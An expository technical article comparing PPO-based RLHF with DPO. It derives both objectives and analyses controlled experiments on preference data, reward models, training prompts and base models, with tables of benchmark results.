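# Controlled experiments on why RLHF with PPO beats DPO: data, reward model, algorithm and sampling

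## What changes when PPO replaces DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's comparisons between answers. To make a chatbot, developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on example answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that the next stage uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

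The model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and training shifts that distribution towards the responses people prefer. One common procedure fits a second network, the reward model, to people's comparisons of responses, then trains the policy on the reward model's scores, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. PPO-trained models often score higher than DPO-trained ones on benchmarks. The two procedures start from the same mathematical objective but differ in many practical respects, so a gap in scores could have any of several causes.

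### Preference pairs and the reward model

DPO and PPO both begin with preference data, in which each entry holds a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a current source. The user preferred the second answer. The label records only that preference, so a model fitted to it has to learn from thousands of other pairs whether the reason was accuracy, length or caution. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists language models and votes on public web posts as other sources of labels.

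To turn comparisons into scores, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, which the DPO derivation depends on.

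The reward model $R$ is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Developers fit it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

which is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. The fitted model can then score any response to any prompt, including responses that no annotator ever read. How far those scores deserve trust is a separate matter. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes a single scale of quality that all annotators share, and it rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Real annotators violate both assumptions to some degree, but PPO and DPO in their standard forms both rely on them.

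### The shared objective

Training a policy to maximise the reward model's score and nothing else tends to go wrong. The reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far from the text it was fitted on can find responses that score well and read badly. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departure from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model:

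$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from the policy $\pi$. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy puts weight on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Measuring the penalty directly requires sampling from the policy, because the average is over the policy's own responses.

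### One PPO step

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO trains a language model, an action is the next token, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an episode is one response. Training repeats the following cycle.

The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. Only the prompts come from a dataset.

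The reward model then scores each finished response. In the implementation that Ivison and colleagues describe, the score arrives at the last token, and every token, the last included, pays its share of the KL penalty:

$$r_t = -\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \;+\; \big[\,R(x,y)\ \text{if } t \text{ is the last token}\,\big]$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty subtracts about 0.035 from the reward for each token that the policy makes twice as probable as the reference model does. A response with many such tokens needs a higher score from the reward model to offset the penalty.

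PPO then estimates the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. Another network, the value model, predicts the remaining reward from each unfinished response. The advantage is the reward that followed, $G_t$, minus that prediction, $V_t$, so $A_t = G_t - V_t$. A good answer to an easy prompt therefore gets little credit, because the value model already predicted a high reward, while a decent answer to a hard prompt gets a lot. Practical implementations use a smoothed version, generalized advantage estimation, to reduce noise.

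Last is the update. Write $\rho_t$ for the probability of token $y_t$ under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that produced the sample. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value that Schulman and colleagues suggest, the clipped objective gives no gradient for a token with a positive advantage once the ratio rises above 1.2, or for a token with a negative advantage once it falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so the policy can still correct a mistake. The value model is trained at the same time to minimise the squared error against the observed returns. The updated policy then becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and generates the next batch.

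PPO thus limits the policy's movement in two ways. The clip limits movement away from a policy that may be only one batch old, while the KL penalty limits total movement away from the reference model. (Ivison and colleagues print the reference model in the denominator of the ratio, where the original algorithm has the old policy.) By default, Ivison and colleagues draw 64 responses, take a single gradient step and draw again, so the ratio is exactly 1 whenever the gradient is computed and the clip has no effect. The update is then a plain policy gradient with a value model, computed on responses drawn from the current policy.

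### From the same objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts by solving the KL-penalised objective on paper. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, works through every line. In short, for a fixed prompt and any reward function $r$, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

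This is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Write $\ell_\pi(x,y)$ for the log-ratio that the KL divergence averages, the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)$ over $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Substituting these definitions into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\ell_\pi(x,y)\big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

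The first term on the right does not involve $\pi$. The second is at its best when the KL divergence is zero, that is, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Nobody can compute it directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, but taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with log-ratio $\ell_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the observed labels gives the DPO loss:

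$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(x,y_c) - \ell_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each 50%, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy gives them about 73% and 27%. Because $Z$ cancels, the difference between the two log-ratios, $\log(0.73/0.27)$, equals the reward difference of 1, up to rounding.

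DPO uses the reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score, so it fits an implicit reward model within the policy. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and each pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. The gradient widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, but it need not raise the log-probability of the chosen one. Each pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.5. The weight is close to 1 for pairs that the implicit reward ranks badly wrong and close to 0 for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

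The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses, so it does not change if both fall by the same amount. In practice, DPO training often lowers both, the rejected response's more than the chosen one's, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, perhaps outside the dataset. Lambert calls this preference displacement and considers it one possible reason why online methods can outperform plain DPO, though he says its exact effect is not well understood.

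The derivation shows that both procedures have the same optimum, but not that two finite training runs will reach it. Reaching it requires that the Bradley-Terry model holds, the data are sufficient, and some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces $\pi^*$. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) drops the last condition but assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In its constructed example with three responses, DPO can move the policy the right way, the wrong way or not at all, depending on how often the dataset compares each pair. The example proves that the equivalence can fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real language models, which have far more capacity than the example's policy.

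### What differs between two runs on the same pairs

Suppose a laboratory takes one SFT model and one set of labelled pairs and trains it once with each procedure. These things still differ:

| | DPO run | PPO run |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | None; the policy's log-ratios do the job | A separate network, possibly larger than the policy |
| Responses | Those stored in the dataset | New ones from the current policy at every step |
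| Prompts | Only prompts with a labelled pair | Any prompts, labelled or not |
| Loss and optimiser | Logistic loss on the margin within a pair | Clipped policy gradient with a value model |
| KL penalty | Implicit in the loss, at the dataset's responses | Measured on the policy's own samples |
| Compute | Training passes over stored text | Reward model training, generation, scoring and a value model as well |

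In a PPO run, a reward model scores the fresh responses without new human judgements. That model is trained on the same preference pairs that DPO uses, so anything PPO gains from the fresh responses depends on how well the model generalises to unlabelled text. The responses in DPO's pairs may come from models other than the policy being trained. Lambert reports that the preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, take the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

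Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while online training keeps generating new ones. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this from the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning, which depends on whether the responses were generated by the current policy or by anything else, including an earlier version of it. A run that trains on responses from a slightly outdated copy of the policy is online but not strictly on-policy.

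The row on the KL penalty hides the subtlest difference. Lambert describes the KL distance in DPO as something that $\beta$ sets explicitly, and at the exact optimum that is right. But the DPO loss contains log-ratios only for responses in the dataset. If a response never appears there, no term in the loss directly restrains its probability. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make this precise through coverage, which they define by the largest value of

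$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

over all prompts and responses, where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the data. If a good policy would give a response 10% probability and the data source gives it 0.1%, the ratio is 100; if the source never produces it, the ratio is infinite. Song and colleagues prove that DPO, and its relative IPO, can guarantee convergence to the optimal policy only if this ratio stays bounded for every possible policy. Online RLHF needs the bound only for policies within some KL distance of the reference model, because it can measure that distance on its own samples and stay inside it. They also prove that when coverage is partial, a DPO-trained policy can end up at infinite KL divergence from the reference model. These are statements about guarantees. They establish that coverage and regularisation could produce a gap, and leave its size on real data to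 experiment.

An experimenter can restrict PPO to the prompts in the preference data or add thousands of unlabelled prompts on a subject of interest, which plain DPO cannot use. The extra compute is harder to avoid, because PPO uses four networks (policy, reference, reward and value) where DPO uses two, and it has to generate every response token by token. Ivison and colleagues report that generation takes more than 95% of PPO training time. For a 13-billion-parameter policy and roughly 60,000 pairs, they report that DPO takes nine hours, while PPO takes three days, plus about ten hours for its reward model.

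### Eight rival explanations

When a PPO-trained model beats a DPO-trained one, the candidate causes are these:

- Data quality: the PPO model learned from better pairs, with more reliable labels or more instructive contrasts.
- Coverage: the pairs contain too few of the responses a good policy would produce, and DPO suffers more from the gaps.
- Freshness of samples: PPO learns from what the policy currently writes, DPO from what some other or earlier model wrote.
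- Reward model accuracy: the separate reward model ranks new responses better than DPO's implicit reward does.
- Loss and optimiser: PPO's update gets more out of the same responses and the same judgements.
- Regularisation: PPO's KL penalty applies wherever the policy puts its probability and stops drift that DPO permits.
- Prompts: PPO trains on more prompts, or on prompts closer to the test.
- Compute: PPO spends more computation, and DPO would catch up on an equal budget.

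Several of these explanations can hold at once, and some overlap. For example, fresh samples improve coverage, but a large fixed dataset can have wide coverage and still be stale. Training both models on the same pairs rules out data quality as a direct cause of the gap, but not the other seven explanations.

### Controlled comparisons, main effects and interactions

A controlled comparison changes one component and keeps everything else the same, including the SFT model, the preference pairs, the prompts, the evaluation and, ideally, the tuning effort. Any other difference that could explain the result is a confound. If a PPO run uses a reward model five times the size of the policy and the DPO run has no access to that model, the reward model's size confounds every claim about the algorithm.

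PPO cannot run without a reward model, so replacing DPO with PPO always changes several rows of the table at once. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another way of training a policy from a reward model, says that comparing its method with DPO in its own benchmark does not give both methods the same information. It says the clean comparison is with PPO, using the same reward model, prompt distribution and budget of generated responses. To find out what separates PPO from DPO, experimenters build intermediate procedures, mainly online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs that the policy has just generated and that a reward model or another language model has labelled.

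Even a clean one-component comparison has a limit, because its answer can depend on where the other components stood. Take two reward models and two prompt sets, train a policy with each of the four combinations, and test all four on mathematics. The scores below are invented:

| Invented scores (% correct) | General prompts | Maths prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Small reward model | 50 | 49 |
| Large reward model | 52 | 59 |

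The main effect of a component is its average effect across the settings of the other. Going from the small to the large reward model adds 2 points with general prompts and 10 with maths prompts, so the main effect is 6. Going from general to maths prompts subtracts 1 point with the small reward model and adds 7 with the large one, so the main effect is 3. Neither average matches any of the four measured changes. The gain from the larger reward model depends on the prompts. This is an interaction, which ReliaWiki's *DOE Glossary* defines as the case where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

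An experimenter who started from the small reward model with general prompts and changed one thing at a time would have seen the larger reward model add 2 points and the maths prompts slightly lower the score. Adding the two effects predicts 51 for the combination, but the invented table has 59, and only running that fourth combination reveals the error. Running every combination, called a factorial design, also makes good use of compute-heavy runs. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* explains that every observation helps estimate every effect, with the observations grouped differently for each one. *Multi-Factor Experiments* adds that the experimenter should control how many runs each combination gets, since equal numbers keep one component's effect from distorting the estimate for another.

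With a single run per cell, part of that 8-point difference between the two gains could be due to the random seed, and repeated runs would be needed to check. The algorithm can also be one of the two factors. Better preference pairs can widen or close the gap between PPO and DPO, even though they can't directly explain why PPO wins when both train on them. A PPO advantage on one dataset therefore may not carry over to another.

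## Changing one component at a time on real preference data

In 2024 Ivison and colleagues, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used public preference datasets to vary four parts of the pipeline one at a time: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts that PPO trains on. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters that the Allen Institute had built on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model.

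They scored every trained policy on 11 benchmarks in six categories. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, measures factuality, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, measures truthfulness. Reasoning combines GSM8K (school maths word problems) with Big Bench Hard. Coding has two benchmarks (HumanEval+ and MBPP+), safety has two (ToxiGen and XSTest), and instruction following has three (AlpacaEval 1, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval). The overall score is the plain average of the six categories, so TruthfulQA makes up a sixth of it, while GSM8K makes up a twelfth because it shares a category with Big Bench Hard.

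Ivison and colleagues did only one training run for each result, citing the cost of the experiments, so a gap of a few tenths of a point means little on its own.

### Fourteen preference datasets with DPO

The first experiment kept the SFT model and the DPO loss and swapped the preference pairs.

| Preference data | Source | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
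| None (SFT model) | | | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | Synthetic | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall | Synthetic | 60,908 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
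| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
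| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

The best and worst datasets are 9.5 points apart, and three of the fourteen leave the policy scoring below the SFT model it started from. Much of that range comes from safety scores. The two lowest-scoring datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers vote between two anonymous models. Training on its 2024 votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, which alone lowered the overall score by 5.6 points. With safety unchanged, the policy would have scored about 57.1, slightly above the SFT model. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally prefer more toxic responses. The same votes raised instruction following by more than six points, so a developer who cared mainly about chat would still find them useful.

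UltraFeedback, the top-ranked dataset, raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6. Preference training on the datasets then available changed how the model answered far more than it changed its factual knowledge. Factuality barely moved with any dataset, and all fourteen policies scored between 54.7 and 55.7.

Ivison and colleagues conclude that synthetic data, where language models supply the responses and usually the labels, works best. The table supports this only for UltraFeedback and Nectar, which take the top three places. The other three synthetic datasets score below HH-RLHF and HelpSteer, which people labelled. The datasets also differ in their prompts, their size and the models that wrote the responses, so comparing rows doesn't isolate the effect of the labeller. Even the two AlpacaFarm rows, one with human labels and one with GPT-4 labels, differ by a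 factor of two in the number of pairs.

UltraFeedback provides the closest thing to a controlled test of the labels, because the better response in each pair can be chosen using either an overall score or the average of several scores for separate qualities. On the same collection of prompts and responses, averaging the separate scores gave a policy 0.7 points better than using the overall score. Reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following each rose by about two points, while coding, factuality and safety each fell by less than one. This evidence is thin, with one run each, but two other results are consistent with it. Ivison and colleagues also trained on different subsets of UltraFeedback, and report in an appendix that scoring each quality separately seemed to matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses. HelpSteer, which also has separate scores for each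 quality, did about as well with 9,270 pairs as HH-RLHF did with 158,530.

If that holds, a model trained with DPO learns more from a pair of mediocre responses with a reliable label than from a pair of excellent responses with a careless one. But the claim covers only one dataset and a limited set of response writers. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared datasets again using newer models, keeping the DPO settings fixed for each model.

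### PPO against DPO on five datasets

For the second experiment, Ivison and colleagues chose the best dataset from each source (StackExchange, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback) and added Nectar and Chatbot Arena 2023. They cut the larger sets to 60,908 pairs. They trained the DPO models directly on these pairs. For PPO, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs and drew the training prompts from the same dataset. The last four columns below give PPO's score minus DPO's.

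| Preference data | DPO overall | PPO overall | Overall gap | Coding gap | Truthfulness gap | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
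| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +0.7 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO has the higher overall score on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The published paper reports that the improvement is significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed paired t-test, which compares the average gap with how much the gap varies from pair to pair, but it does not specify which scores were paired. If they are the five overall scores, the published figures give t = 3.0 and p = 0.04. Recomputing those scores from the category results, which removes some rounding, gives t = 2.7 and p = 0.053. The evidence for a positive average gap is therefore moderate, and rounding affects whether it meets the 5% threshold.

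PPO's average leads over DPO in safety and coding come mostly from a few datasets. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it lost far less of the SFT model's safety than DPO did. On the other four datasets, PPO trails DPO in safety by an average of 0.2 points. In coding, PPO scored between 45.6 and 47.7 on every dataset, close to the SFT model's 45.1, while DPO ranged from 39.0 to 45.9. Most of PPO's coding lead comes from StackExchange and Nectar, where DPO lost coding performance and PPO did not.

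Nectar also has the largest gap in DPO's favor. DPO raised truthfulness there from 56.6 to 68.1, while PPO raised it only to 60.1. Perhaps the PPO runs stayed closer to the SFT model, so they kept its coding ability but learned less from the preference pairs. The UltraFeedback results fit this explanation poorly, because PPO gained more than DPO there in both categories. Comparing the two policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model would help test this explanation, but the experiment matched the data and not the divergence.

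PPO led by an average of 1.3 points in reasoning. Ivison and colleagues found that the PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning when given a maths problem, even without worked examples in the prompt, and suggested that this may explain the gain. PPO also led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, warned against trusting such scores blindly. In *RLHF roundup*, an issue of his newsletter Interconnects, he described the PPO models as very wordy despite their high AlpacaEval results.

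Reducing the size of the datasets affected scores about as much as changing the algorithm. DPO scored 57.8 with the full StackExchange dataset, 58.1 with all of HH-RLHF and 59.2 with all of Nectar, each higher than PPO's score with the reduced version of the same dataset. PPO might also have improved with the full datasets, but Ivison and colleagues did not test this. The experiment therefore leaves open whether PPO would still beat DPO for someone who already has the extra labelled pairs.

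PPO and DPO had the same labelled pairs and the same source of prompts, so neither data quality nor prompts can directly explain the 0.7-point gap. Other possible causes remain, including the new responses that PPO generated during training, as Ivison and colleagues acknowledge. Lambert (2024) said "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why" in a talk about the study, *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*.

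### Four reward models

If PPO wins because its reward model scores new responses accurately, a better reward model should widen its lead. The third experiment tested this with reward models of two sizes, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and two sets of training pairs. The narrow set was UltraFeedback alone. The mixed set added HelpSteer, Nectar, StackExchange, HH-RLHF and PRM800k, which labels steps in maths solutions.

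Ivison and colleagues first tested the reward models without training a policy, using RewardBench and best-of-N sampling. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better response in a test pair the higher score. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from the SFT model, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and evaluated the selected responses on the benchmarks that need long answers. All four reward models scored the same responses, so only their scores differed. They then ran PPO with each reward model, always on UltraFeedback prompts.

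| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, narrow | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, narrow | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

In direct tests, the reward models differ by nearly 19 points on RewardBench and more than 4 on best-of-16, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The 13B mixed model had the highest RewardBench score but produced the weakest policy. The 70B narrow model ranked first on best-of-16 and produced the best policy, but the 13B narrow model ranked last on that test and produced the second-best policy.

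Ivison and colleagues ran all four combinations of reward model size and training data, so the two effects can be separated. Going from 13B to 70B raised the policy's overall score by 0.6 points with narrow data and 0.2 with mixed data. Going from narrow to mixed data lowered it by 0.6 points at 13B and 1.0 at 70B, even though the reward models trained on mixed data did as well or better on RewardBench. Ivison and colleagues suspect that noisy StackExchange pairs harmed the larger model, which has more capacity to fit them.

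Most of the best reward model's gain also comes from one benchmark. Replacing the 13B narrow model with the 70B one raises GSM8K from 53 to 58, which accounts for about 0.4 points of the 0.6-point overall gain. The 70B mixed model has the best AlpacaEval 2 score by a wide margin but improves little in maths over the 13B models.

These results suggest that reward model accuracy is not a large, general cause of PPO's lead, at least within the range tested, but they do not rule it out. Best-of-16 leaves the SFT model unchanged, whereas PPO keeps updating the policy, so a reward model that ranks the SFT model's responses well may still score the policy's later responses inaccurately. The overall score also includes multiple-choice tests such as MMLU that preference training hardly affects, so any gain in long answers has less effect on it.

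The KL penalty and the length of training also affected the results. PPO worked with a weaker KL penalty when it used the 70B narrow model than when it used the 13B one, so comparing the two at a single penalty could favour either. Longer training kept raising AlpacaEval scores but lowered GSM8K and IFEval scores. Which reward model looks best can therefore depend on when training stops and which benchmark is used.

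### Training prompts

PPO can train on unlabelled prompts, and the fourth experiment used this first to target maths. Ivison and colleagues trained policies with each of the four reward models on three sets of prompts: 20,000 random prompts from UltraFeedback, maths-related prompts from several datasets, and the GSM8K training questions. They then evaluated all twelve policies on the GSM8K test.

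The SFT model scored 46%. With GSM8K training questions as prompts, both 70B reward models produced large gains, and the best policy reached 62%. PPO used the reward model's scores for each attempt, not the answers to those questions. Policies trained with the 13B narrow reward model did worse with either set of maths prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts, even though the maths prompts were closer to the test. The gathered maths prompts also worked poorly with the 13B mixed and 70B narrow reward models.

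The reward model and the prompts interacted. Prompts similar to the test questions helped when the reward model could score the answers accurately, and hurt when it could not. Ivison and colleagues think the weaker reward model generalised poorly to prompts unlike those in its training data. If so, PPO was pushing the policy towards answers whose high scores were unreliable.

In a second test, Ivison and colleagues examined whether better-chosen prompts improve performance across tasks. They added 20,000 maths and 20,000 coding prompts to UltraFeedback's, then drew 60,908 at random from the combined pool to keep the number of prompts unchanged.

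| Reward model | GSM8K, UltraFeedback → remixed prompts | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, narrow | 53.0 → 54.5 | 47.7 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| 13B, mixed | 51.0 → 50.5 | 46.8 → 43.8 | 61.6 → 60.9 |
| 70B, narrow | 58.0 → 56.5 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 62.8 → 62.4 |
| 70B, mixed | 51.5 → 52.0 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 61.8 → 61.1 |

The overall score fell with all four reward models, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Maths and coding scores rose in some cases and fell in others. Coding fell with both mixed reward models, although their training data included StackExchange, which has many programming questions. Adding all the gathered prompts to the full UltraFeedback set did not help either. Ivison and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of UltraFeedback's prompts, which already include enough maths and code that shifting the balance towards them mostly reduces training on other tasks.

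### A second base model

The published version of the study adds runs on Llama 3 8B, a newer Meta model, fine-tuned on the same examples as Tülu 2 and then trained with the same settings.

| Llama 3 8B policy | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.6 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 42.6 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 56.2 | 55.6 | 71.4 | 50.4 | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 57.0 | 55.9 | 69.6 | 56.0 | 64.9 |
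| PPO, 70B reward model | 60.8 | 55.0 | 72.8 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, remixed prompts | 40.6 | 48.2 | 62.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 |

PPO beats DPO by 0.8 points in the Llama 3 runs, and the larger reward model adds another 0.9. The accompanying text lists "DPO performing better than PPO" among the trends these runs share with the earlier ones. Both the table and the earlier experiments show the opposite, so the two names are almost certainly reversed by mistake.

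PPO's overall lead changed less from Llama 2 to Llama 3 than its breakdown by category did. On Llama 3, nearly all of the lead comes from instruction following, where PPO is ahead by 5.6 points. In coding, its strongest category on Llama 2, it is ahead by 0.3 points. Earlier in 2024, Interconnects had reported less success with PPO on other base models than on Llama 2, so the Llama 3 results may reflect later improvements, or Llama 3 may simply be a favourable case.

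The remixed prompts hurt performance far more than before, lowering the score by 6.9 points overall and 20 points in reasoning and leaving the policy below its own SFT model. The text says only that mixed prompts did not improve performance. A single run can't show whether those prompts reliably harm this model or whether training broke down once.

### How the ranking depends on the levels

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important of the four components, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and finally the prompts. Interconnects presents the results as cumulative steps. DPO on HH-RLHF adds 1.3 points to the SFT model, switching the data to UltraFeedback adds another 2.9, and switching from DPO to PPO adds another 1.2. After that, neither a larger reward model nor extra reasoning prompts gave reliable gains.

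The gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. DPO scored 57.8 on the reduced HH-RLHF data. Switching the data to UltraFeedback first adds 3.2 points, and then switching the algorithm to PPO adds 1.2. If the algorithm changes first, it adds 0.1 points and the data then adds 4.3. Both orders end at 62.2. The order matters because PPO's advantage over DPO was larger on UltraFeedback than on HH-RLHF.

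The five-dataset comparison allows a fairer test because it includes every combination of dataset and algorithm. The dataset scores, averaged over the two algorithms, range from 55.3 for Chatbot Arena to 61.6 for UltraFeedback. This 6.3-point spread is about nine times the 0.7-point difference between the algorithms, averaged over the five datasets.

Without the best and worst datasets, the remaining three (StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar) span 1.6 points, and the gap between the algorithms falls to 0.3. Data still has the larger effect, but removing two datasets shrinks its measured effect by three quarters without changing how preference training works. A range also tends to grow with the number of options, and there were five datasets but only two algorithms. The average difference between pairs of datasets is more comparable to the single difference between PPO and DPO. It is 2.8 points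 with all five datasets and 1.0 with the middle three.

In this table, the choice of data matters more than the choice of algorithm under every reasonable comparison, though the margin depends heavily on which datasets are included. The algorithm can matter more in other settings. For example, a team that already has UltraFeedback and is choosing between its two kinds of label could gain 0.7 points from the better labels and 1.2 from PPO.

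| Component | Change | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data, with DPO | Chatbot Arena 2024 to UltraFeedback | +9.5 |
| Preference data, with DPO | HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback | +2.9 |
| Preference data, with DPO | UltraFeedback's overall labels to fine-grained | +0.7 |
| Algorithm | DPO to PPO, on UltraFeedback | +1.2 |
| Algorithm | DPO to PPO, on HH-RLHF | +0.1 |
| Reward model | 13B to 70B, narrow data | +0.6 |
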